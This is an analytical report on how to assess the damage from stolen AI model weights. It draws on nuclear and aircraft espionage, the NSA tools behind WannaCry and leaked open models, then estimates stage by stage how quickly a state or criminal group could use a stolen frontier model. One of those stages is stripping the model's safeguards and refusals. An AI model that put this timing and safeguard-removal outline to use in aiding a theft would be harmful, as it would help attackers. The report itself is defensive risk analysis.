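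### American warhead data and China

In 1995, a Chinese agent gave the CIA a secret Chinese document with information about the W-88, the warhead on American Trident submarine missiles. US intelligence agencies released the findings of a damage assessment on China's nuclear spying in April 1999, and a House select committee under Christopher Cox released a declassified report on the subject that May.

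The agencies' team was unusually careful about the limits of its knowledge. Robert Walpole, the national intelligence officer for nuclear programmes, led analysts from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense and Energy Departments and other agencies, along with weapons designers from the national laboratories. According to the CIA's *DCI Statement on Damage Assessment* (1999), they examined China's nuclear programme to find where American information had played a role. Walpole told them to separate what they knew, what they didn't know, what they couldn't know, what they judged from evidence and what they speculated from experience. A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah then reviewed their work and agreed with it.

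Walpole's team concluded that espionage had "probably accelerated" China's development of future nuclear weapons by helping it concentrate on promising designs and avoid dead ends. But the team saw no resulting modernisation of China's deployed missiles after about twenty years of Chinese collection. It also noted that China had long been able to put several independently aimed warheads on its large missiles but had not done so. Two weeks earlier, President Clinton had said that China had "at best, only marginally increased its deployed nuclear threat" in 15 years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2000).

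The Cox Committee reached much more alarming conclusions than the agencies did. Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues (1999) compared the two sets of findings in *The Cox Committee Report*, a critique from Stanford University. Part of the dispute was about evidence. The committee said that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including every one then deployed on a ballistic missile. The agencies said they didn't know whether China had obtained any blueprints or design documents. A senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times (1999) that experts couldn't determine how much China had obtained or in what form.

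John Spratt, a Democrat on the Cox Committee, sided with the agencies on this point. In the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*, he wrote that the only design data known to be lost concerned the W-88 and an older warhead, the W-70. The W-88 has several thousand parts, and most people who understood it doubted that China had drawings of them all. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent the agent who delivered the 1995 document, so China may have wanted the Americans to see it. Analysts still concluded that it contained real American design information.

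The Cox Committee and the agencies also disagreed about how much of China's progress could be attributed to the theft. The committee concluded that the theft had saved China years of work, arguing that the 45 nuclear tests China had carried out by 1996, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, were too few to develop modern warheads on its own. The agencies did not estimate how many years were saved. They listed other possible sources of China's progress, including conferences, publications, press leaks, declassified documents and its own research, and said nobody could determine how much each had contributed. The test count is suggestive, but a country that starts late may need fewer tests because it can learn from published work which approaches succeed.

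Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who wrote the Stanford chapter on warheads, doubted that China could do much with partial information. He thought it extremely improbable that a country without drawings would or could copy a specific design, though it might use the same ideas to improve its own designs. He was also sceptical about stolen computer codes, the programs that simulate an exploding weapon. They contain many adjustments based on tests of particular designs, so they can mislead someone working on a different one. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon based on foreign codes, which might even contain deliberate errors.

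Panofsky's main argument was that any new warhead would need nuclear tests, which China had promised to stop. The argument applied only to designs that China had not yet tested. The Cox Committee believed that stolen information had already helped with the warheads China tested between 1992 and 1996, just before it signed the test ban treaty. Panofsky accepted that China had tested a device possibly similar in principle to the W-88, but said no report had shown that it came from stolen information. Much of the evidence on that question was classified.

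They also disagreed about what counts as damage. Both sides thought smaller warheads could help China put long-range missiles on trucks, where an enemy would have trouble destroying them. The Cox Committee saw this as a threat. Panofsky thought it might make a crisis safer, since a country that expects its missiles to survive an attack has less reason to fire first. More intelligence could not have settled this, so an assessor would have to report how China's abilities changed separately from whether the change was good or bad.

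Johnston and colleagues' critique also had weaknesses. It relied on the public version of the Cox Committee's findings and dated the intelligence agencies' assessment to 1998, before Walpole's team existed. Michael May, who edited the critique, had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, and another contributor worked there. The Cox Committee had accused the weapons laboratories of poor security, so both had some reason to resist its conclusions.

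The question remains open more than 25 years later. Harvard researcher Hui Zhang concluded from new Chinese-language sources that China can make smaller and lighter warheads than experts had commonly thought (*Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications*, 2025). The National Institute for Public Policy argues from public data that two Chinese warheads could be versions, at least in part, of the American W76 and W88. But designers with similar requirements may arrive at similar weapons, so a resemblance is weak evidence of copying.

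The importance of small warheads has also changed. When Panofsky wrote, China had some twenty missiles that could reach the United States, and he expected that number to no more than double within a decade. By mid-2024, the Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads of all ranges. A harm estimate that assumed China's force would stay small could have been reasonable in 1999 but later become too low.

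The victims' reactions also did harm. Johnston and colleagues describe how, after the Cox Committee's conclusions appeared, China cancelled or postponed joint work with American laboratories on verifying arms control and guarding nuclear material. In Britain, MI5 kept Fuchs's innocent colleagues under surveillance for years, and Kassimeris and Price argue that this damaged several careers. A developer that treated its foreign-born engineers as suspects after a theft might lose people it needed to build its next model.

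### The F-35 and Chinese stealth fighters

In a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, said that China had stolen many of the plans for the F-35, an American stealth fighter, and used them to build a copycat. He said the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property. He also said the attackers started with less secure contractors and used that access to reach others. As evidence that China copied the aircraft, he showed a picture of the two fighters side by side.

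There is better evidence that F-35 data was stolen than that it was used to copy the aircraft. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2009 that intruders had stolen several terabytes of data about the F-35's design and electronics, though the most sensitive material was on computers with no internet connection. In 2016, Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty in an American court to conspiring with hackers who stole data on military aircraft. Prosecutors had listed the F-35 among the hackers' targets.

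The Chinese aircraft most often compared with the F-35 is the FC-31, which first flew in October 2012. The two look alike from some angles, but any aircraft designed to deflect radar needs similar slopes and edges. The FC-31 has two engines rather than the F-35's one, so its designers can't simply have copied the airframe. Early versions used Russian engines, which suggests that the stolen files had not enabled China to build a suitable engine of its own.

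Stolen data would probably have been more useful for features a photograph doesn't show, such as radar-absorbing materials, sensors and software. To prove that it helped, investigators would need Chinese engineering records, or signs that Chinese engineers skipped experiments that others had to do. No such evidence appears to be public. Even if the stolen files helped, China didn't publicly display the J-35A, a land-based fighter developed from the FC-31, until November 2024, more than 15 years after the first reports of the theft. The $50 billion figure is what the United States spent, so it is a poor estimate of what China saved.

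### The NSA tools and WannaCry

In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that had belonged to the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, used a flaw in how Windows computers share files over a network to let an attacker run commands on another computer without its user clicking on anything. The WannaCry attackers, whom the American and British governments identified as North Korean, used it within a month of its release.

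| Date | Event | Days from EternalBlue's release |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | The hacking group Buckeye uses a related NSA tool | More than a year before |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues an update that repairs the flaw | 31 before |
| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 0 |
| 12 May 2017 | WannaCry spreads around the world | 28 after |
| 27 June 2017 | A second attack, NotPetya, spreads with the help of EternalBlue | 74 after |

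WannaCry encrypted the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to restore them. Its makers had to supply the encryption program, the code that searched for new victims and a way to collect the money. The part they wrote worked much worse than the part that was stolen. Victims had no reliable way to get their files back by paying, and a British researcher stopped most of the spread within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before running.

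The victims could have installed Microsoft's update, which had been available for 59 days. Lohn explains that such delays are common because some systems can't easily be shut down or restarted, and updates occasionally crash computers. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the NSA had warned Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. If so, before the public release the agency had identified at least part of what it had lost and acted on it. No full assessment of the loss appears to be public.

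The damage began before the Shadow Brokers' release. In May 2019, the security company Symantec reported that Buckeye, a group other researchers have linked to China, had been using a version of an NSA tool called DoublePulsar since March 2016. The tool installs a hidden entrance on a computer an attacker has broken into. Buckeye's version differed from the published one, and Symantec suggested the group might have reconstructed it from network traffic after the NSA used it in an attack. An assessor who dated the loss from the release would have missed at least a year of use, and three years passed before the public learned of it.

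### How far know-how limits a thief

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi offered a general explanation for the limits of stolen weapon designs. They argued that designers rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and can't fully write down, such as a sense of which calculations to trust. American weapons designers told them that theory and computer programs never settled every question, so the work depended on judgement that took years to learn. MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at countries that began with a great deal of written information. The Soviet Union had a stolen plan and Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, yet neither built a bomb faster than the Americans, who had started with much less.

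Dean's remarks in 1950 support the same argument. He said only about 150 people in the United States knew how to make the bomb, at a time when thousands more had worked on parts of it. Panofsky's objection about stolen codes is an example of this argument, because the codes' adjustments make sense mainly to people who know the tests behind them.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli extended the argument to other weapons in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that weapons have become so complex that copying one is much harder than it used to be, even with digital espionage. Before the First World War, Germany quickly learned to build battleships comparable to Britain's. In their account, China had far more access to foreign technology but still struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, especially its engines. A modern aircraft depends on thousands of parts, and a small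 error in one can cause problems in others. Engineers learn to prevent these problems mainly by building aircraft.

The historical comparisons are limited evidence because the Soviet Union and Britain were short of uranium, money and industrial plant after the war, as well as experience. The length of their programmes can't show which shortage mattered most. The Soviet copy also worked on its first test. R. Scott Kemp, who studies nuclear proliferation, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that small teams in several countries had built basic centrifuges for enriching uranium with little or no foreign help. If he is right, people can learn some of the necessary skill fairly quickly by experimenting.

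Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh challenged the Gillis in *International Security*, the journal that had published them. One problem with using the F-22 as the standard is that China may not need to match it. A somewhat worse fighter, built in larger numbers and flown near China's own bases, could still make American operations much more dangerous. Stolen data could therefore do considerable damage without producing an equal weapon.

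A lack of tacit knowledge also limits a thief less when the stolen item is a finished product. The NSA's programmers needed rare skill to find the Windows flaw and write EternalBlue, a program that exploited it reliably, but WannaCry's makers could use the stolen program without that skill.

### Weights compared with blueprints and tools

A set of weights is closer to a finished product than to a blueprint, although it has something in common with both.

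| | Bomb or aircraft design | Hacking tool | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the taker still has to build | The weapon, and often the factories | A program that puts the tool to use | A working installation on its own or rented chips |
| Scarce supplies | Uranium, plutonium, engines | Almost none | Chips |
| Testing | Slow, expensive and often visible | Quick, on ordinary computers | Quick, private and limited mainly by chips |
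| Risk of exposure through use | Low for the design itself | High, since targets can capture the tool | Low, since targets see only what the model produces |
| What reduces its value | New defences or better weapons | An update that repairs the flaw | Better models elsewhere, and repairs to the flaws it finds |

As with EternalBlue, someone who steals a model's weights can use them without most of the tacit knowledge that went into making them. Much of the developer's skill went into training the model, and the thief would need that skill mainly to build a successor, though running the copy also takes some engineering. Theft of research notes and training code is closer to the Fuchs case, because the thief would still have to carry out the research that the notes describe.

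No test ban like the one Panofsky relied on applies to a stolen model. A weapons laboratory can't easily check a stolen design without an explosion that other countries may detect. A thief with weights can give the model a thousand problems overnight and see how many it solves. If the software has an error, the thief can fix it and try again the next day. Missing information is therefore less of an obstacle than it was for China's warhead designers, at least for faults that show up in the answers.

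Chips are only partly like uranium. Both have a minimum useful amount, because a bomb won't explode with too little plutonium and a model won't run well if its weights don't fit in memory. But a bomb uses up its plutonium, while the 16 chips in the earlier example can run 24 agents today and another 24 tomorrow. A thief can also rent chips by the hour from companies that don't know what the chips are running, an option the Soviet Union didn't have for plutonium. A shortage of chips therefore limits how widely a thief can use a model more than whether it can use the model at all. The comparison with uranium is much closer for a government that wants to run millions of agents.

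Unlike a stolen hacking tool, a stolen set of weights can't be made useless by a software update. Microsoft's update stopped EternalBlue from working on every computer that installed it. Defenders can still repair the individual flaws that a stolen model finds, and the developer can use its own copy to look for them first and warn defenders, much as the NSA reportedly warned Microsoft. But EternalBlue depended on flaws that one update repaired, while a capable model may find thousands. Lohn says that software maintainers already receive more AI-generated reports of flaws than they can handle, and that some have closed the programmes that pay outsiders to find them. Defenders may therefore repair the flaws too slowly for early warning to help as much as it could have in 2017.

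Buckeye's experience also doesn't apply to model weights. The group may have obtained its tool by observing a target's traffic when the NSA used the tool against it. A thief who attacks a network with a stolen model sends commands and programs to that network but keeps the weights on their own computers. The victims might recover and reuse those programs, but they would not get the model. A stolen model is therefore less likely than a hacking tool to spread by accident, although the thief can still sell or publish it.

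When stolen weights reach an AI company that already builds its own models, the closest precedent is China's theft of US warhead data. China had more than thirty years of nuclear experience, and the stolen information probably helped it choose between designs it might have reached anyway. A company that studied a stolen model or trained on its outputs would also mix what it learned with its own research, published papers and the work of engineers hired from competitors, and an assessor might never be able to separate these sources. Walpole's team acknowledged this difficulty with China's warheads but still gave a judgement on the direction of the effect.

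The Damage Assessment Review Panel, Jeremiah's group, added that American research had generally kept the United States ahead of countries that copied its weapons, and that cuts in research were making such losses more serious. Similarly, an AI developer that keeps improving its models should stay ahead of whoever stole them. Stopping work for six months after a theft to rebuild security might prevent a second theft, but it would also let the thief keep pace with the developer for six months longer.

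## Time from theft to use, with a worked estimate

The makers of WannaCry used a stolen tool within a month of its release, while the Soviet Union took almost four years to build an atomic bomb from a stolen plan. A thief with model weights has no reactors to build, so the delay should be closer to a month than to four years. An assessor can estimate it more precisely by splitting the time into stages and estimating each one.

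### Six stages

1. Recovering and checking the copy. The thief reassembles the files, decrypts them if necessary, moves them to suitable machines and looks for missing parts. Moving five terabytes takes about 11 hours at one gigabit per second and nearly five days at a tenth of that speed.
2. First correct output. Engineers load the weights and get the model to write sensible text.
3. Performance close to the original. They find the less obvious errors and make the model fast enough to be useful.
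4. Removing the safeguards, if the thief needs to.
5. Integration. The thief connects the model to its own tools, data and staff, then uses it for its own purpose for the first time. The time to operational use ends here.
6. Use at scale.

The first two stages have to come in order, because the best way to check that a copy is complete is to see whether it runs properly. After that, much of the work can overlap, so one team can train away the refusals while another makes the model faster. Some of the integration can happen before the theft. A group that already runs hacking agents on a free model has the software, the list of targets and the people to handle the results, so it mainly has to swap in the stolen model.

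A criminal group will probably spend longest getting the first correct output, which depends on one or two skilled people and on finding enough connected chips to rent. With only one set of chips, it also has to do the later stages one after another. An AI company is more likely to spend longest on performance, since it can't build a business on a copy that costs ten times too much to run. If it only wants to train its own model on the copy's outputs, it can start as soon as those are correct. A state laboratory can give most stages their own teams, so its slowest stage may be integration. It has to move the model into a secure building, check it for the hidden triggers Lohn described, and persuade an intelligence service to change how it works.

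### The leaks of 2023 and 2024

Someone posted a link to Meta's LLaMA weights on the forum 4chan on 3 March 2023. Eight days later, the programmer Willison (2023) had the version with 7 billion weights running on a MacBook. He used llama.cpp, Georgi Gerganov's free program for running LLaMA on ordinary computers, and compressed the model to about four gigabytes. Willison reported that another programmer got it running the next day on a Raspberry Pi, a very cheap small computer, at about ten seconds per token. On 13 March he linked to Alpaca, a version that Stanford researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

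The Mistral leak led to use even faster. A user called "Miqu Dev" posted the files on or about 28 January 2024, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. TechBriefly (2024) reported that by 30 January another user had tested the model on a local machine and claimed that it beat every model except GPT-4 on one benchmark. The next day, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed copy of an old model (Dataconomy, 2024). He didn't say when the employee had copied it, so the two days cover only the time from publication to use, and the time from theft to use could be much longer.

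A frontier model would take longer to put to use than either of these leaked models did. A model of 5 trillion weights at one byte each needs more than a thousand times as much memory as Willison's copy, so engineers would have to spread it over dozens of chips. The leaked models' architectures were also known. Meta had published a paper and working code with LLaMA, and had already sent the weights to approved researchers. Mistral had built its model on Meta's Llama 2, as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* explains, so existing software could run it. Enthusiasts also worked on these leaks together, and a secretive thief would lack that help.

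### Running the large open-weight models of 2026

Moonshot published the 2.8 trillion weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026. Umans, a company that sells access to models it hosts, had K3 running for customers before the day ended, according to its *Kimi K3 from day zero*. Umans says it received no advance briefing and had only the public download.

However, Umans relied on vLLM and SGLang, two public programs for running large models that others had already adapted to K3. vLLM (2026) described that work five days before the release. Moonshot shared the architecture early and contributed the first version of the code, and engineers at NVIDIA and AMD wrote kernels for their own chips. Moonshot had launched K3 as a hosted service on 16 July but held back the weights for 11 days at the suggestion of the vLLM team, which wanted time to test the software against a finished model. Baseten,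 another hosting company, prepared for the launch with pre-release versions of both programs.

K3's unusual design made this preparation necessary. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says most of the assumptions in such software fail somewhere in that design. In most of K3's layers, for example, the software keeps a running summary of fixed size instead of separate results for every earlier token. To resume a saved session, it needs the summary from exactly the right point in the text. To do this efficiently, the vLLM team had to change how its program managed memory.

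Moonshot released a technical report, kernels and software for running agents along with Kimi K3's weights, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gave users a command for starting the model on one machine with eight chips. Thieves without the developer's software would have to do the work that made that command possible themselves. That work took engineers from several companies at least 11 days, with the developer's help.

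Getting K3 to run was also much easier than getting it to serve many users. On 16 of Nvidia's B200 chips, Umans' first installation could safely handle only two long agent sessions at once, and it stalled with four or eight. A different arrangement of the same chips had room for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each. Umans used newer chips when it opened K3 to all its customers on 1 August, five days after the release. Few criminal groups could expect to move that fast, because Umans was already processing a trillion tokens a week.

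*DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked the performance of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, from its launch in late April. vLLM and SGLang ran it well on Nvidia chips from the first day, but on AMD's MI355X chips each user at first received only one or two tokens a second. At two tokens a second, a hacking agent would need almost six days to write a million tokens. AMD's engineers increased throughput more than a hundredfold by day 26.

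Nvidia's own program, TensorRT-LLM, had a worse problem. Part of it was written for a model 4,096 numbers wide, but V4 Pro is 7,168 wide. Nvidia's engineers removed the check that reported the mismatch, and the program then ran without crashing but produced invalid output. Shan and colleagues didn't diagnose the cause until around day nine, and their correction took a few more days to be approved. These were experts working on a documented model, and they could compare its output with correct output from other programs.

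Even an installation that works from the start can become much more efficient. PyTorch's *Serving DeepSeek-V4 on GB300 with SGLang* (2026) reports that output per chip on Nvidia's GB300 system rose about fivefold between April and June at the same speed for each user. Part of the gain came from turning on a feature that guesses several tokens ahead and has the model check them. A thief with similar chips who also steals the developer's finished software might get most of this benefit immediately.

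Support for Chinese chips can also arrive quickly. The vLLM team noted that separate add-ons let V4 run on chips from Huawei and Cambricon. But according to Shan and colleagues, DeepSeek had partly designed V4 for Huawei's chips, which an American developer would have had no reason to do.

The fastest example from a very small team is a program for running V4 Flash on Apple computers, written by antirez, the programmer who created the Redis database. V4 Flash is a smaller relative of V4 Pro, with 285 billion weights. Ecosyste.ms (2026) dates his public code to 6 May, about two weeks after the model's release. He called the first days "chaotic", and he was working from a published design and other people's open-source code.

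### A worked estimate for a state and a criminal group

Suppose a thief who wants to use a closed model for hacking copies its 5 trillion weights from a server that was running it, along with the tokenizer and most of the inference software. Running the model takes about 80 H200s, according to the earlier chip calculation. If the thief is a state, it already has these chips, while a criminal group has to rent them.

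In the tables, "measured" means somebody recorded the time for an open-weight model, "inferred" means the time was adjusted from such evidence, and "assumed" means it is a guess. Nobody has measured any of these stages for a stolen frontier model. The last column shows the total if one stage takes its high value and the others take their central values.

For the state, in days:

| Stage | Low | Central | High | Basis | Total if only this stage is high |
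|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering and checking the copy | 1 | 4 | 21 | Assumed | 95 |
| First correct output | 1 | 14 | 60 | Low measured, central inferred, high assumed | 124 |
| Performance close to the original | 5 | 30 | 90 | Low measured, central inferred, high assumed | 138 |
| Removing safeguards, at the same time | 1 | 7 | 30 | Inferred | 78 |
| Integration and first use | 7 | 30 | 120 | Assumed | 168 |
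| Time to operational use | 14 | 78 | 291 | | |
| Further time until use at scale | 14 | 60 | 240 | Assumed | |

The low values for output and performance come from Umans' experience with K3. The central value for the first correct output is 14 days, slightly longer than the 11 days between K3's launch and the release of its weights, because the thief has most of the software but no help from the developer. The central value for performance is 30 days, close to the 26 that AMD's engineers needed for their hundredfold improvement. The high values allow for a thief who has to replace missing software or move the model to domestic chips. Safeguard removal adds nothing to the total because a separate team finishes it while others work on performance.

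For the criminal group, which does everything in turn on the same rented chips:

| Stage | Low | Central | High | Basis | Total if only this stage is high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering and checking the copy | 1 | 3 | 14 | Assumed | 73 |
| First correct output, including finding chips | 3 | 30 | 180 | Low and central inferred, high assumed | 212 |
| Acceptable performance | 3 | 14 | 60 | Low and central inferred, high assumed | 108 |
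| Removing safeguards | 1 | 5 | 21 | Inferred | 78 |
| Integration and first use | 2 | 10 | 45 | Assumed | 97 |
| Time to operational use | 10 | 62 | 320 | | |
| Further time until use at scale | 7 | 30 | May never happen | Assumed | |

The estimate of 30 days for the group to get its first correct output is roughly double the time antirez took with a much smaller model. The group's central total is shorter than the state's because the group accepts a slower, less accurate copy and needs nobody's approval to use it. But the group's total applies only if it succeeds. If the group has only a 40 percent chance of ever getting correct output, it will probably never use the model.

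The cost of chips could also stop the group. At $3 per chip-hour, 80 chips cost $5,760 a day. If the group rents them from the start of the second stage, it will have spent about $340,000 by its first use in the central case and almost $1.8 million in the high case. Many groups would give up before then, or try to sell the copy.

The total for the state depends most on the assumed integration time. Raising that from 30 days to 120 lengthens the total from 78 days to 168, and open-weight releases provide no evidence about it. Government analysts may be able to improve the guess if they know how long the same intelligence service took to start using earlier free models. The total for the group depends most on the time to the first correct output. The developer can narrow that estimate by timing how long engineers who have never worked on the model take to get one.

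The low total assumes that every stage goes unusually well, and the high total that every stage goes unusually badly, so each is less likely than the corresponding value for any one stage. Both are still plausible, because the same strong or weak team may work on several stages. The average delay is probably longer than the central total because stages can run late by more than they can finish early. Integration at the state laboratory, for instance, can finish at most 23 days early but may run 90 days late.

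### The clock starts at the theft

The thief can start work as soon as it has the files, even if the developer hasn't noticed the theft. Any delay in discovering the theft therefore leaves the developer less time to warn likely targets and help them repair their systems.

In the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, investigated in 2025, intruders went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The median was 122 days in espionage cases, and also in cases involving North Koreans who had taken remote IT jobs at the victim company, which is another way to reach a developer's servers.

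With the state's estimate above, the warning period would be:

| State's first use | Theft discovered after 14 days | Theft discovered after 122 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days after the theft (low) | None | First use was 108 days earlier |
| 78 days (central) | 64 days | First use was 44 days earlier |
| 291 days (high) | 277 days | 169 days |

In the central case, a developer that took as long to detect the theft as the typical espionage victim would begin its damage assessment six weeks after the state had started using the model. The 14-day median would be a poor guide to such a theft because it includes many cases in which criminals told the victim about the attack. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), attackers did so in 14 percent of all cases and 44 percent of those involving ransomware. Somebody who wants to use stolen weights secretly has no reason to tell the victim.

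Mandiant's figures count from the intruder's arrival rather than from the theft of the weights, so the table is too pessimistic for some cases. An intruder who needs 60 days to reach the weights would have had them for only 62 days by day 122. But Mandiant can only count intrusions that somebody eventually noticed, and noticing an intruder doesn't immediately reveal what the intruder copied. Half of the espionage cases also lasted longer than the median. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian spies had undetected access to some of their victims for about 14 months, according to Sella Nevo in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024).

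A late discovery can also leave the date of the theft uncertain. Mandiant found that intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden-access program, lasted 393 days on average, while many organisations keep logs for only 90. If an intruder copied the weights in the first 303 days of such an intrusion, 90-day logs would no longer include the traffic records. The assessor would then have to allow for the earliest plausible theft date, and the model could already have been in use for most of a year.

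### How long the advantage lasts

A thief's advantage starts with its first use of the model. It ends when a free model, or one of the thief's own, becomes equally good for the purpose, or when the thief has finished what it wanted to do. For the first of these endings:

remaining advantage = lag of the alternative − age of the model at the theft − time to operational use

The model's age counts from its release, so it is negative if the thief took it earlier. Using the central estimates, and lags of 120 and 210 days to represent the four to seven months that AISI and CAISI measured for GLM-5.2, the advantage in days is:

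| When the thief took the model | State, 120-day lag | State, 210-day lag | Group, 120-day lag | Group, 210-day lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days before release | 132 | 222 | 148 | 238 |
| On the day of release | 42 | 132 | 58 | 148 |
| 60 days after release | None | 72 | None | 88 |

A thief who takes a model that has been on sale for two months may gain nothing on tasks where free models catch up quickly. The theft of an unreleased model matters more, partly because the thief has longer to use it before free models catch up, and partly because competitors have had no chance to learn from its outputs.

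Free models don't improve at a steady rate, so it is hard to predict when a stolen model will lose its advantage over them. DeepSeek's August version of V4 Pro has the same number of weights as the April preview, but its score on one programming test rose from 12.8 to 62.7, according to DeepSeek's own figures, quoted by DeepInfra (2026). A better programming model stolen in July could have lost most of its lead with that one release. A stolen model's lead could also last longer than expected if the companies behind the best free models stopped publishing their weights.

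Nevo gave a longer estimate in his 2024 interview, saying that stealing a model might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. That now looks too long for general ability, since anyone can download a model only months behind the best. It may still be right for a government that can't get the chips or engineers to run large models well, but that government would have the same trouble running the stolen copy.

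He was more concerned about someone using a model "to do something terrible", and pointed out that the developer's next model would do nothing to prevent this. That is true, because a newer model doesn't weaken the thief's copy, whether it is closed or free. But if the newer model is free, the theft no longer adds to the danger.

In cyber operations, a thief may do most of its harm even with a very short lead. The state in the earlier example finished a thousand attempts on 50 organisations in about five days, so it could do that eight times in a 42-day lead. An intruder who entered a network on the last day of the lead and went unnoticed for 122 days, the median for espionage, would still be there four months after free models had caught up. Prompt updates would not protect every target either. Mandiant estimates that attackers now exploit a flaw, on average, a week before a patch is available.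 A model that finds unknown flaws would give its user many more chances to attack before a patch exists.

A criminal group can also get results quickly if its partners are ready. Mandiant found that groups that specialise in network break-ins now hand access to other criminals after a median of 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022, because they set up their partners' tools in advance. Using a stolen model for the break-ins would speed up only the first step, but the rest of the arrangement is already in place.

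How much the theft speeds up the thief's AI research depends on the model the thief already had. With the speed-ups in the earlier example, a laboratory without a comparable model would complete 28 extra days of work during a 42-day lead. One that already had a fairly good model would gain about five days. Either way, the laboratory would keep the results after the stolen copy became outdated.

The laboratory could also use those 42 days to train its own model on the copy's outputs. That model might then catch up with the stolen one sooner, and the formula above would understate how long the advantage lasted, because the theft caused the improvement. An assessor should instead use the date the laboratory would have caught up without the stolen weights, which may be months after it actually did.
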